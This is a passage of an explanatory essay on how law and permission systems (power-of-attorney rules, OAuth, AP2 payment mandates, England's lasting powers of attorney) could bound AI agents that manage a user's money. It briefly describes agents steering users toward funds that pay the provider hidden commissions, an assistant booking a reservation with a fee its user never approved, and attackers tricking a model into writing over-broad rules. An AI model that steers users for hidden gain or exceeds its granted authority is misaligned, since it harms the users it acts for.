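*Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), gives the most direct answer to Ana's question. It proposes that the law impose a duty of loyalty on developers, who train the underlying models, and on deployers, who offer the finished agents to users. The software itself, which could not pay a judgment, would not owe the duty.

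Genasci Smith and colleagues think courts are unlikely to find such a duty in the existing common law, because they say an agency relationship requires the principal to exercise direct control over the agent. The principal needs only a right of control, but their conclusion is probably still correct, because Ana has no such right over the company that made the program. She has the right to instruct the program and switch it off, but not to tell the company which partners to sign or how to train its models. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore call for legislation, with agency law as a template.

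The companies would have at least four obligations:

- to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions, such as referral fees;
- not to steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm the users' interests;
- to use the data they collect only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else;
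- to get the user's express consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

Under these rules, Ana could sue her provider if the statute gave individuals a right to sue. The hidden commission would breach the obligation to disclose, and the more expensive fund would breach the rule against steering. If the program bought the fund without asking her, the provider may also have broken the rule on consent. The duty would apply only to a company whose agent was acting with the user's authority, and only within the scope of that authority. This might excuse a company that trained the model but knew nothing about the deal with the fund, though courts would have to decide how much control over an agent is enough for the duty to apply.

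Genasci Smith and colleagues concede that lawsuits by individuals would not be enough. Users cannot see that a program has steered them, and most would lose too little to justify hiring a lawyer, as with Ana's $700 a year. They therefore also call for action by regulators. One of the brief's proposals is that companies report unauthorized actions and financial losses to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency.

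Critics of similar proposals for social media companies doubt that a business can be loyal to its users and its shareholders at once. Kolt quotes Lina Khan and David Pozen, who wrote that a fiduciary with sharply opposed loyalties "teeters on the edge of contradiction". Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that health care and finance already manage such conflicts, and they would start with those sectors. How persuasive this reply is depends on how the provider makes its money. A company that charges Ana $20 a month can afford to recommend the cheaper fund. If a company instead earns most of its income from partners who pay for recommendations, a real duty of loyalty would end its business model, and the company can be expected to lobby against it.

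### What Ana could do today

For now, Ana's position depends heavily on a contract she probably hasn't read. Suppose the provider's terms of service offer all recommendations "for information only", make her responsible for every transaction in her account, and cap damages at a year's subscription, or $240. Clauses like these are common in consumer software. The first makes it harder to argue that the provider promised her a suitable investment. The second repeats what the rules on electronic contracts already imply, that the program's orders count as hers. Because of the cap, Ana might not recover even the first year's extra fees if she won a claim for breach of contract.

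A clause stating that the provider is not Ana's agent would not settle the question, because under section 1.02 of the Restatement the parties' label does not control whether they have an agency relationship. A court would look at what they agreed to do. But disregarding the label helps Ana only if the facts show an agency relationship, and she would again face the problem of control.

Ana's brother could not have protected himself so thoroughly, because the Uniform Act does not let a power of attorney excuse dishonesty. The Act sets no such minimum for a software company's terms, so Ana would have to rely on general contract law, under which a court may refuse to enforce a clause that is grossly unfair or shields deliberate fraud.

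The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 might give Ana more protection. It imposes fiduciary and disclosure duties on firms that give investment advice for a living, and a provider that picks funds for its customers may look like one. The provider will reply that it sells a general-purpose assistant. Even if Ana won that argument, the Act would not help the shopper who paid $450 instead of $425.

Recent legislation has not filled the gap. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, Congress had passed no comprehensive law on AI agents as of August 2026. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft from June, would require providers to register with the FTC and forbid agents from benefiting the provider at the user's expense. That ban would cover Ana's case almost exactly, but a discussion draft gives her no rights. Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024, then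 repealed and replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The replacement mostly requires transparency and narrows consumers' rights over automated decisions.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes producers strictly liable for defective products, including software, and eases the burden of proof. Cheong and colleagues see it as a model for AI agents. But the directive compensates only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not cover losses from an overpriced fund.

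The lawsuits that have drawn the most attention concern other harms. Cheong and colleagues list pending cases against Character.AI, whose chatbots allegedly encouraged a minor to harm himself, and against the maker of ChatGPT over suicides. They conclude these cases do not yet establish a doctrine of liability for AI agents.

That leaves consumer protection law, under which the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its endorsement guidelines, companies should disclose connections that might affect how much weight people give a recommendation. The agency's 2024 cases against AI companies were about exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims for its "AI lawyer". Genasci Smith and colleagues think hidden steering could support an unfairness case, but it is unclear whether the agency will bring one. Ana cannot sue under the federal statute herself, though many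 states have similar laws that let consumers sue.

Her most realistic claim today is probably against the provider, under one of those state laws, for concealing the commission. She would be alleging deception instead of disloyalty, and she could lose because of that difference. If the provider mentioned "compensation from selected partners" somewhere in its terms, it will argue that it concealed nothing, whereas her brother would have needed her informed consent to take a commission.

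## Deciding how much authority to grant

Ana may recover little after a loss, so how much authority she grants at the start matters a great deal. American law has a worked-out method for deciding this. The principal chooses from a list of subjects on the standard form in NCCUSL's Uniform Act, then initials any acts she wants to allow from a second list of riskier ones.

### Choosing subjects

The first list has thirteen subjects, including real property, stocks and bonds, banks, insurance, retirement plans and taxes. The principal initials each subject she wants the agent to handle, or initials the line "All Preceding Subjects" to grant authority over all thirteen.

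Initialing a single subject can give an agent more authority than the principal would guess. Suppose Ana initials "Banks and Other Financial Institutions" so that her brother can pay her bills. Under section 208, he may also close her accounts, open new ones at a bank he chooses, apply for credit cards, and borrow money using her belongings as security. Section 203, which applies to every subject, also allows him to sign contracts on terms he finds agreeable, settle claims, hire an accountant, and read messages meant for her. His authority also covers property she acquires later, such as a $50,000 inheritance that she receives next year and puts in a new account.

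The form has a few blank lines for special instructions, where Ana could write "only to pay household bills from my current account". If she leaves them blank, her agent gets every power in the section.

### Acts that need an express grant

Under section 201, an agent may do the following only if the document expressly allows it:

- create, change or end a trust during the principal's lifetime;
- make a gift;
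- create or change rights of survivorship, which pass shared property to the surviving owner;
- create or change a beneficiary designation;
- delegate the agent's authority to someone else;
- give up the principal's right to benefit from a joint and survivor annuity, such as a pension that continues for a widow;
- exercise powers that the principal holds as a fiduciary for other people and is free to delegate;
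- refuse property on the principal's behalf, such as an inheritance (states may leave this one out).

A power to do everything the principal could do herself does not include any of these powers. NCCUSL excluded them because they put her property and estate plan at particular risk. If an agent sells her car at a fair price, she has the money instead, but if the agent gives it away, she gets nothing in return. A change of beneficiary can go unnoticed until she dies. Delegation can put her affairs in the hands of someone she never chose. Under the 1988 model form, authority over insurance included the power to name a beneficiary, but NCCUSL later removed it.

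Even an express power to make gifts is capped by default. Under section 217, the agent may give each recipient no more than the annual exclusion from federal gift tax, which is $19,000 in 2026, or twice that if the principal's spouse agrees to share the gift. But the Act doesn't limit the number of recipients, so Ana's agent could give ten people $19,000 each, or $190,000 of her $192,000. A vaguer rule restrains the total. Gifts must fit the principal's known objectives or, if the agent doesn't know them, her best interest, which includes her future needs and her history of giving.

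Unless the document said otherwise, Ana's brother also could not make gifts to himself, even with an express power to make gifts. By default, only an agent who is the principal's spouse, ancestor or descendant may use the power to give themselves an interest in the principal's property. This rule would not have restricted Anthony Marshall, because he was his principal's son.

### How courts read broad words

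Long before the Act, American judges traditionally read powers of attorney strictly, confining sweeping phrases to the kinds of business that the rest of the document described. Many refused to let an agent make gifts under a clause authorizing "all acts" the principal could do. The results were hard to predict, and families had to go to court to learn what a document meant.

The Act replaces much of this guesswork. A general grant now covers all thirteen subjects, and where two subjects overlap, the broader authority controls. It covers the eight listed acts only if the document names them. But a principal who grants all thirteen subjects can no longer count on a judge to read them narrowly. Borrowing, for example, is not one of the eight acts, so a general grant covers it, even though it can ruin her just as a gift can.

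No such rule holds back the dangerous acts when Ana types "run my finances".

### What a narrow power costs

One drawback of narrow powers is that banks can more easily refuse them. The Act generally gives a bank seven business days to accept a notarized power or ask for more proof, such as a lawyer's opinion, and five more once it has received that proof. But the bank may refuse if it believes in good faith that the agent lacks authority for the transaction. If the document lets Ana's brother "pay household bills", a clerk could reasonably doubt that he may cancel her gym membership. States can also choose a version of the Act that penalizes refusal only when the power follows the standard form, which gives an unusual, carefully limited document less protection.

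A narrow power also causes problems when something unexpected happens. A principal who has lost capacity cannot sign a second document to fill a gap in the first, so her family may need the guardianship that the power was supposed to avoid. This is a good reason to make a durable power broad.

Ana is healthy and has a phone, so she can approve an extra payment in seconds. Narrow limits are therefore much less of a burden to her than they would be to an incapacitated principal, but they still have a drawback. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, warn of "prompt fatigue", in which users who get too many requests approve them without reading. Forty requests a month could therefore protect Ana less than four would.

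### Permissions in software

When one online service needs access to another, the two often use a standard called OAuth 2.0. South and colleagues give the example of a traveler who wants her online calendar to show her flights. The calendar service sends her to the airline's login page, where she signs in and approves a request to read her bookings. The airline then gives the calendar service a token, a kind of digital key, which the service presents whenever it retrieves the bookings. She doesn't have to give the calendar service her password, and the token keeps working when she is offline.

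A token's permissions are called scopes. A scope resembles a subject on the Uniform Act's form because the user approves a short label whose coverage someone else has defined. If Ana's bank offers separate scopes for viewing transactions and making payments, she can grant the first without the second. But if "make payments" is the only payment scope, she cannot use it to set a monthly cap or approve only certain payees.

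One proposal to add such detail is IETF's *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026), a draft submitted to the body that sets internet standards. It would have attached restrictions to each action an AI agent may take, but the draft's status page, IETF's *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0*, lists it as expired.

South and colleagues propose a fuller credential with three parts. The first identifies the user, and the second the AI agent. The third is a delegation token, signed by the user, that links the other two and can state what the agent may do and when its authority ends. A bank would check all three before acting. If Rosa had put her $500 limit in such a credential instead of keeping it private, the wine merchant would have received it with the order.

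A computer can check whether a payment comes from the current account or from savings. Checking whether the payment belongs to the task of "paying bills" is much harder, because something has to decide what counts as a bill. South and colleagues therefore recommend defining a credential's limits by accounts, files and other resources. Ana would write "pay my bills but leave my savings alone", a language model would translate that into a formal rule, and she would approve it before it took effect. The researchers concede that she might miss a mistake in the translation, and that an attacker might trick the model into writing a rule that allows too much. Their design also depends on banks and shops agreeing to read the credential.

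### Signed limits on payments

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, applies similar ideas to shopping. It calls its signed digital records "mandates". AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* uses the example of a person who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the stage, for no more than $1,000. If she won't be there to approve the purchase, it works like this:

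1. The AI agent drafts an "open" mandate that lists her conditions, such as approved sellers and a maximum price.
2. A screen that no language model controls shows her the conditions. She confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the system signs the mandate.
3. When the tickets go on sale, the agent fills a basket and signs a "closed" mandate for that exact purchase.
4. The seller compares the basket with her conditions, and the company that supplies the payment details does the same with the payment.
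5. If both checks pass, the payment goes through. If either fails, the agent receives an error.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary fixed code for the checks in step 4, so a language model's output cannot override them, however persuasive or confused it is. But the protocol allows one company to fill several or all of the roles. Ana's provider could supply the AI agent, the approval screen and the payment details. In some versions, the provider's key signs the mandate instead of hers. The checks would still catch the AI agent's mistakes, but they would protect Ana less well against a provider that wanted to cheat her.

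AP2 also has no standard condition for "close to the stage". Its purchase conditions cover sellers and specific items, so the agent would have to turn her wish into a list of acceptable tickets.

### Helpers and their limits

A human agent needs express permission to delegate his authority, but section 203 lets him hire lawyers, accountants and even investment managers who make their own decisions, so the line between hiring help and delegating is not very sharp. In either case he cannot pass on authority he doesn't have. Ana's brother could not let an accountant sell her house if he had no power to sell it himself. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

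AI agents often split a job among helper programs that the user may not know about. South and colleagues describe a project-management agent that requests financial data from an accounting agent. The accounting agent replies with a precise statement of its presumed access, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset. The user or the first agent then approves it, but if the agent gives the approval, no person has checked the access.

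The current version of AP2 does not cover delegation between AI agents. Several internet drafts do, although they are proposals and not standards. *Agent Passport System (APS)* (Pidlisnyi, 2026) describes chains of delegation in which no program can pass on more scope, spending or time than it received. IETF's *Delegated Agent Authorization Protocol (DAAP)* (2026) provides for "cascade revocation", in which canceling one agent's authority also cancels any authority that agent passed on.

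A rule that no helper may have a higher limit than the agent that appointed it does not limit the helpers' total spending. Suppose Ana's program has a limit of $3,700 and gives three helpers the same limit. Together they could spend $11,100 without any of them exceeding it, so they need to draw on one shared budget. The cap on gifts in section 217 has the same weakness, because each new recipient adds another allowance. The documentation for Dakota's payment software requires an overall ceiling whenever a customer adds a payee, because each payee would otherwise have a separate budget.

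### Limits for Ana

If Ana tells the program to "run my finances" and gives it full logins, she exposes all $192,000. If she instead allows only bill payments from her current account, capped at $3,700 a month, and excludes her savings, the program can spend at most $44,400 a year, of which $40,800 would go on her ordinary bills anyway. She could lose everything in an afternoon under the general grant, but with the cap she can lose at most $3,700 in a month, and she can stop the program when she sees the first bad statement.

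The cap leaves $300 a month above her usual bills of $3,400. The program would have to ask her before paying for a $1,200 boiler repair. The $600 transfer to savings would also exceed the cap, since it would bring the total to $4,000, but a standing order at her bank can handle that without an AI agent. The cap also means the program could not put $100,000 into the fund that pays its provider a commission.

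The permission systems could express some of these limits better than others.

| What Ana wants | OAuth scope | Credential proposed by South and colleagues | AP2's *Payment Mandate* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to savings | If the bank offers permission by account | If the bank enforces it | Yes, by naming the allowed means of payment |
| Payments only to named companies | If the bank offers such a scope | If the bank enforces it | Yes |
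| At most $3,700 a month | If the bank offers such a scope | If the bank enforces it | Yes, with a separate mandate for each month |
| Payment only of bills she really owes | No | Only as an instruction to the program | No |

The monthly cap is awkward in AP2 because a mandate's budget is a total for its whole life. A budget of $44,400 for the year would let the program spend all of it in January. Setting the mandate to recur monthly doesn't help, because that allows only one payment a month and Ana has several bills. She could sign twelve mandates, each valid for one month with a $3,700 budget. The first version of AP2 focuses on cards, with bank transfers planned for later, so it might not cover her rent.

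Ana also needs her own version of the Act's second list, naming acts the program may never do on a general instruction alone. Gifts, beneficiary changes, delegation and borrowing belong on it. Sending email may belong there too, since Vogel (2026) argues in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* that permission to read an inbox should not become permission to send email. Some of these limits depend on other companies. If Ana's pension company lets one login change both her address and her beneficiary, she cannot grant the first power without the second.

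### Why the limit must sit outside the program

Suppose Ana gives the program her full logins and types, "Pay only my bills, spend no more than $3,700 a month, and never touch my savings." Those are the right limits, but she still has $192,000 at risk because only the program's interpretation of her instructions keeps it from moving the savings.

An AI agent can misinterpret even a simple request. Vogel cites a *Forbes* report about Jason Yeh, an investor who asked an AI assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, and he faced a $200 cancellation fee he had never approved.

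South and colleagues conclude that plain-language instructions cannot reliably enforce a limit on their own, partly because a phrase such as "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts. If the bank blocks access to the savings, the program cannot move them even if it misreads Ana's instruction. AP2's *Agent Authorization* recommends tighter limits than human users would normally need, even for agents that behave well.

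The bank is the obvious place to set an outside limit, but banks may not cooperate. Vogel reports that JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not admit unvetted outside agents, and that the brokerage Schwab was blocking unauthorized ones. David Sacks, a White House adviser, replied that customers had shared their data willingly. Under the Uniform Act, a bank that unreasonably rejects a notarized power of attorney can face a court order and the other side's legal fees, but the Act provides no remedy when a bank turns away an AI agent.

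Ana can get most of the benefit without a new protocol. She could open an account at a second bank, with no overdraft, and have her own bank top it up to $3,700 on the first of each month. The program would have the login for that account only. It might still pay the wrong bill, but it could not spend more than the account holds.

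## Making sure the principal understands: warnings, witnesses and notaries

A separate account holding $3,700 limits what Ana can lose, even if she does not understand what she has authorized. Her email and pension have no such limit, so she needs to know what a program could do with them before she gives it access. Anyone who signs a power of attorney also needs to understand what they are authorizing, and the law tries to ensure this through formalities such as printed warnings, witnesses and notarized signatures.

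### What a notary does not check

Suppose a son takes his mother to a notary to sign a power of attorney. She thinks it will let him collect her pension while she recovers from an operation, but it also lets him sell her house. The notary looks at her driver's license, hears her confirm that the signature is hers, and stamps the page. He has done his job properly even though she still doesn't know that the document lets her son sell the house.

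A notary usually confirms only that the right person signed. Witnesses can add a little more. On New York's form, they state that the principal told them the document reflects her wishes and that she signed it voluntarily. Neither the agent nor anyone who may receive gifts under the document can be a witness, but New York's signing rules don't keep them out of the room. A frightened mother might tell the witnesses that the document reflects her wishes while her son sits next to her.

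Neither the notary nor the witnesses have to explain the document. A printed warning can do that, if the principal reads it. Having to find witnesses or initial a dozen lines may also slow her down enough to reconsider. Other warnings are for the agent, who may not know that he has legal duties. English law goes further and requires an independent person to certify that the principal understands what she is signing.

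### Light rules and strict ones

The Uniform Act requires little beyond the principal's signature. If she cannot write, someone else may sign at her direction, provided she can see or hear it happen. The Act does not require notarization, but under section 105 a notarized signature is presumed genuine. The Act's protection for banks that accept a power and its penalties for banks that refuse one apply only to notarized powers. A principal who wants her bank to cooperate will therefore see a notary anyway. North Carolina's version of the Act requires notarization.

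The standard form in section 301 begins with a page of information. The principal reads that her agent will be able to deal with her money whether or not she can act for herself, that she should choose someone she trusts, and that she should get legal advice if she has questions. A second warning comes just before the riskier acts, each of which needs her initials. NCCUSL wanted the separate initials to emphasize how serious these powers are and to stop her from granting one by accident. But the form is optional, and a lawyer or a website can produce a valid power of attorney with no warning in it.

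New York, Pennsylvania and California are stricter. New York State Senate's *Statutory short form power of attorney* (2021) includes a caution that the agent can spend the principal's money and sell her property "without telling you". Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Powers of Attorney* requires the document to open with a notice in capital letters, which explains, among other things, that the principal can grant the power "to give away all of your property while you are alive".

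California requires a warning on printed forms that people use without a lawyer. The warning, which FindLaw reproduces, covers the agent's power to use the principal's property as security for a loan. The cautions on the Uniform Act's form don't mention borrowing.

| | Uniform Act | New York | Pennsylvania | California (printed forms for people without a lawyer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be present besides the principal | Nobody, though the Act encourages a notary | A notary and two witnesses, one of whom may be the notary | A notary and two other witnesses | A notary or two witnesses |
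| Warning to the principal | Only on the optional form | Compulsory | Compulsory, and she must sign it | Compulsory |
| Agent's signature | Not needed | Needed before he can act, with a notary | Needed before he can act | The form must include a statement for him to sign |
| If the principal's warning is missing | No effect | The power is invalid | The agent must justify his actions if someone challenges them | Third parties who relied on the power in good faith keep their protection |

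In New York, a power of attorney without the required warning is invalid, so the penalty falls on the principal. If she has since become incapacitated, her family may need a guardianship. In Pennsylvania, the document remains valid, but an agent whose actions under it are challenged has to show that he acted properly. Pennsylvania's rule seems better, because an honest agent with receipts can meet that burden much more easily than a dishonest one.

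### Warnings for the agent

The Uniform Act's form ends with a page for the agent about his duties, his liability, and the events that end his authority. He doesn't have to sign it, and since he can accept the role by paying a bill for the principal, he may never read it. A bank can ask him to certify, under penalty of perjury, that the principal is alive and has not revoked the power, but this does more to protect the bank than to inform the agent.

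In New York and Pennsylvania, an agent has no authority until he signs. Under the New York State Senate's *Creation of a valid power of attorney; when effective* (2023), his authority begins on the date he acknowledges his signature before a notary. He also states that he has read the document and accepts his legal responsibilities. A Pennsylvania agent acknowledges three duties, the same three that a power of attorney cannot remove under the Uniform Act.

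California's notice is the most alarming. It warns agents that they may be prosecuted for fraud or embezzlement if they transfer the principal's property to themselves without specific authorization, and also for elder abuse if the principal is 65 or older.

A page like this is useful to an honest nephew who doesn't know he must keep his aunt's money separate from his own. It also makes it harder for a dishonest nephew to claim afterwards that nobody told him. It probably would not have stopped Anthony Marshall, who had lawyers to advise him.

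### New York's experiment with strictness

New York tried making its formalities much more demanding with a law passed in 2008. The law took effect in September 2009, six months later than planned. Calareso's *Problems/Benefits of the New Power of Attorney Statute* reports that opponents had lobbied hard for a delay.

Under this law, the standard form had to reproduce the statute's exact wording. A principal who wanted her agent to be able to give away more than $500 a year also had to sign a second document, the statutory gifts rider. The New York State Bar Association's *Power of Attorney New York Statutory Gifts Rider* (2010) opens with its own caution. The main form needed a notary, the rider needed a notary and two witnesses, and the principal had to sign both on the same occasion. Gifts are a common route for abuse, so the law sensibly made her stop and sign again before allowing them.

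Lawyers soon complained about the form. The New York State Bar Association's *New York Should Revise Current Power of Attorney Form* (2016) reports that a bar working group concluded it was "too complex and prone to improper execution". The group's chair, Ellen Makofsky, had clients whose modified forms were longer than the wills she had written for them.

According to the memo supporting the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S6501A* (2017), which Senator Hannon introduced, the form had more than 20 places to initial, and people routinely signed it incorrectly. If nobody noticed a mistake until the principal had lost capacity, she could not sign a new form. The rider was supposed to make principals more aware of the danger of gifts, but the memo concludes from the experience of lawyers and their clients that it had not. The memo gives no count of failed documents.

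The exact wording also backfired. Its supporters had expected banks to accept a form that was identical everywhere, but bank staff had no time to compare a long document with the statute word by word, and banks went back to refusing every form except their own. The form's complexity was only partly to blame, because a cautious clerk would have refused even a one-page form. Duane Morris' *Welcome Changes to New York's Power of Attorney, Statutory Gifts Rider Laws* (2021), a law firm's note to clients, points out that banks faced no penalty for refusing a power of attorney but could be liable for accepting an invalid one.

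New York replaced these rules in June 2021. A form now needs only to "substantially conform" to the statute's wording, the rider is gone, and the threshold for gifts that need special permission has risen from $500 to $5,000. Judges can also penalize banks for unreasonably refusing to accept a power of attorney, as the New York State Bar Association's *Governor Signs Chapter Amendment as Part of New Power of Attorney Law* explains. But the new law is stricter in one respect, because every power now needs two witnesses as well as a notary, as the association's *New York’s New Power of Attorney Law* notes. Hannon's bill would have required only a notary.

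New York changed the wording, the rider and the penalties at the same time, so any later improvement would be hard to attribute to one of them. But its experience does show that requiring a second signature can create another opportunity for paperwork errors without making people more careful.

Families can catch some of those mistakes early by showing the document to the institutions that will have to accept it. The *Uniform Statutory Form Power of Attorney* (2023) from LAFPP, the pension fund for Los Angeles firefighters and police officers, recommends filing the document in advance. If the fund cannot accept it, the member still has time to sign a new one that it can.

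The current New York form still has weaknesses. A principal can list the letters of all fifteen kinds of authority on one line and initial only that line. One of the fifteen lets the agent delegate his powers to anyone he chooses. Under the Uniform Act, the principal would have to initial that one separately. The form lists another, "business operating transactions", without explaining it. Marshall cited that phrase to justify his pay rise.

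### Whether anyone understands the warnings

WillMaker's *Notices on Powers of Attorney*, a help page from a company that sells legal forms, says, "Nobody knows if these warnings are effective." Researchers could find out with a simple experiment. They would ask 200 people who had just signed a power of attorney, half on a form with a warning and half on a form without one, whether their agent could now sell their house, give away their savings or borrow in their name. Neither the survey behind the Uniform Act nor the case for New York's reform relied on evidence of this kind.

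WillMaker includes a notice for the principal in every state, even where the law doesn't require one. One of its reasons is that banks recognize the blocks of capital letters as a sign that the document is authentic. So a warning may help the bank clerk even if the principal doesn't read it.

A signed warning can also be used against the person it was meant to protect. Pennsylvania's notice ends with a statement that the principal has read it, or had someone explain it to her, and understands it. If she signs without reading it, her agent still has written evidence that she understood it.

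### What Ana should see first

When Ana connects the program to her bank, the bank may ask for a password and a fingerprint. Like a notary's stamp, these prove that Ana gave the permission but not that she understood it. She learns very little from a label such as "make payments".

A more useful screen would list the worst things the program could do with the access she is about to give it. For full access to her bank accounts and email, the list might look like this:

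- It can send all $192,000 in your accounts to anyone.
- It can send emails that appear to come from you.
- It can open password-reset emails and use them to get into your other accounts.
- It can do all of this without asking you first.

A state prints the same form for everybody, so the form cannot include Ana's $192,000 balance, but software can look it up. Ordinary fixed code should produce the list from the permissions, because a language model might leave something out. AP2, the payment protocol, already shows users their conditions on a screen that no language model controls. The risk is easier to show for payments than for email access, because someone who approves a $1,000 limit for concert tickets can see roughly how much she might lose, and email access has no such figure.

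New York's experience suggests that legislators who make a list like this compulsory should specify what it must cover but not its exact wording. Providers could then soften the language somewhat, so a regulator would need the power to reject a misleading version.

Ana should also have to switch on each dangerous permission separately, with all of them off by default. Reading her email should be one of these permissions, since Pennsylvania and North Carolina don't let even a human agent read the principal's electronic messages without an express grant. An "allow everything" button would defeat the purpose of separate switches. The Uniform Act's form has a single line for granting all thirteen ordinary subjects, but no such line for the riskier acts.

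Pennsylvania's rule on missing notices would also work well here. If a provider never showed Ana the list and its program then put $100,000 into a fund, the provider would have to prove that the purchase was proper. It holds the program's logs, so it is in a much better position to do this than she is. But the existing statute probably wouldn't help her, even if a court treated the provider as her agent. The statute exempts powers contained in documents for commercial transactions, and the provider's terms of service seem to be such a document.

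### A month of practice

These states' signing rules don't impose a waiting period before an agent can act. A New York agent may sign the same afternoon as the principal or years later, even if the principal has since lost capacity, and nobody has to check with the principal again first.

An AI agent could easily start with a trial period. For the first month, Ana's program could read her accounts and draft payments without sending any. If it proposed moving $100,000 into a stock fund, she would learn that it treats "run my finances" as including investing, and she could correct it before any money moved. A printed warning could not have included this, because nobody would have known how the program would interpret her words until it acted on them.

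She would have to pay her own bills for another month, which is a small burden. The trial would include most of her regular bills, but it would miss a yearly insurance renewal. It also wouldn't show how the program reacts to a fake invoice unless one arrived that month. A month might be too long for an older person who needs help immediately, and a low spending limit from the first day would be a better start.

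### A signature from the provider

A notice threatening the program with prosecution for embezzlement would be pointless. A developer can include the agent's duties in the program's instructions, which may well change how it behaves, but doing so doesn't give Ana anyone to sue.

Instead, the provider could sign a short statement modeled on Pennsylvania's acknowledgment, and would have to give it to Ana before the program gained access to her accounts. Pennsylvania's text covers the principal's expectations, good faith and the limits of the agent's authority, but does not mention loyalty. Ana would want one more sentence promising that the provider will get her consent before taking payments from companies it recommends.

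This would strengthen the weakest part of her case over the hidden commission, because she could show that the provider had broken a promise instead of having to argue that its silence was deceptive. Few providers would volunteer such a promise while their competitors offered none, so a statute would probably have to require it.

### Requests that nobody reads

All of this adds screens, and people get used to clicking through them, so South and colleagues' warning about prompt fatigue applies here. New York's twenty sets of initials suggest that paper forms have the same problem.

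Suppose Ana has approved 300 harmless payments in a row, and the next request is fraudulent. She has little reason to look at it closely. If she approves it, her click would do her more harm than good, because the provider could use it as proof that she agreed to the payment.

The separate switches avoid most of this because Ana sets them once, and the monthly cap lets ordinary bills go through without a request. She might then get three or four requests a month, for unusual cases such as the $1,200 boiler repair. Each request could show the amount, the payee and, where it applies, that she has never paid this company before. A "don't ask again" button should bring up the same worst-case list as any other dangerous permission, because pressing it grants standing authority, though Ana may only want to get rid of one annoying message.

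Providers can also test their requests far more easily than a state can test a paper form. With Ana's agreement, a provider could occasionally show her a fake request that no careful person would approve, such as $900 to a company she has never heard of, and cancel it whatever she clicked. If half of its customers approved the $900, the provider would know those customers had stopped reading, and it could no longer treat their clicks as informed consent.

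## Using an independent certificate and a public register: England's lasting power of attorney

A provider that tests whether Ana reads its requests has an interest in the result. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires an independent person to judge whether the principal understands the power of attorney, and a public office to register it before her agent can use it.

### Making and registering the document

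A lasting power of attorney (LPA) is the English version of a durable power of attorney. There are two types, each with its own form. One covers property and money, and the agent can use it as soon as the Office of the Public Guardian registers it, if the principal agrees. The other covers health and welfare, including medical treatment and moves into a care home, and takes effect only when the principal cannot make the decision herself.

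Suppose Margaret, a 74-year-old widow in Leeds, wants her son Daniel to manage her money. *The Lasting Powers of Attorney, Enduring Powers of Attorney and Public Guardian Regulations* (2007) set out the order of events:

1. Margaret reads the form's section on her legal rights and responsibilities, or someone reads it to her. She completes her part and signs in front of a witness. She also lists up to five people who should hear about the registration, or states that there are none.
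2. A "certificate provider" signs to confirm that she understands the document and that nobody is pressuring her.
3. Daniel reads the same section and signs in front of a witness. He states that he understands his duties, including the duty to act in her best interests.
4. Margaret or Daniel notifies the people on her list and applies to the Office.
5. The Office notifies whichever of them did not apply, and then waits four weeks. Anyone who received a notice has three weeks to object.
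6. If the Office finds no defect and no objection stands in the way, it registers the document.

If Daniel applies for registration, Margaret can stop it by objecting, unless a court finds that she lacks the capacity to object. Other people need a legal ground. They can tell the Office that Daniel is bankrupt, for example, or ask a court to find that he used fraud or undue pressure, but a daughter has no ground if she only thinks she would do the job better.

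The notices protect Margaret only if she lists someone to receive them. The regulations once required a second certificate when the principal listed nobody, but they no longer do. A son who fills in the form for his mother may therefore suggest leaving the list empty, and if she agrees, his sisters will not be notified.

The Act allows more variation in wording than New York's old law did, because the Office must accept a form that differs immaterially from the official one. But it is strict about the steps. Under section 9, reproduced in Mental Health Law Online's *MCA s9 text*, a document that breaks the rules "confers no authority". Professional Paraplanner's *Tens of thousands of lasting power of attorneys rejected every year* (2026) gives a provisional figure of 39,781 rejected applications in 2025/26, about one in 40, down from 48,945 the year before.

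The Office of the Public Guardian received 1,589,500 applications that year, or about 6,300 every working day. The office took an average of 45 working days to register and send out each document, against a target of 40. According to the government's guide, *Make, register or end a lasting power of attorney*, each application costs £92, so a person who wants both types pays £184. People who earn less than £12,000 can apply for a reduction. After some kinds of mistake, the principal can apply again within three months for £46.

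### What the certificate provider has to check

The certificate states the provider's opinion on three points, as they stand when the principal signs:

- she understands the purpose of the document and the scope of the authority she is giving;
- nobody is using fraud or undue pressure to induce her to make it;
- nothing else would prevent the document from creating an LPA.

Margaret could choose a friend who has known her personally for at least two years, or someone with relevant professional skills, such as a doctor, solicitor or social worker. The regulations exclude her own family, Daniel and his family, and any employee or business partner of Margaret or Daniel. If she lives in a care home, they also exclude its owners, managers and staff, and their families. An agent under any other lasting power Margaret has made cannot certify this one.

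A friend acting as certificate provider needs no expertise, and until recently it was unclear how much they had to do before signing. In the leading case, *TA v The Public Guardian*, as reported in WTLR (2024), a woman known as KA made one LPA of each type in 2021, both appointing her daughter as sole agent. The certificate provider was a close family friend who had once been the daughter's mother-in-law. The friend had asked KA whether she was happy with the documents, and KA had said yes. Later that year, investigators found signs that KA wanted all three of her children to act together.

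The daughter argued that the Act requires a certificate and lets the certificate provider decide how to reach an opinion. Parklane Plowden's *TA v the Public Guardian and duties of a Certificate Provider* (2024), a note by the Public Guardian's barrister, calls it absurd that, on this argument, an LPA could be valid even if the certificate provider had never spoken to the principal.

The trial judge held both documents invalid, and in December 2023 Mrs Justice Lieven dismissed the daughter's appeal. In passages quoted in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *LPAs*, she reasoned that a certificate is valid only if the certificate provider actually formed an opinion on all three points, and that a court may check whether the provider did so. Capacity alone is not enough, because someone can be capable of understanding a document without ever having read it.

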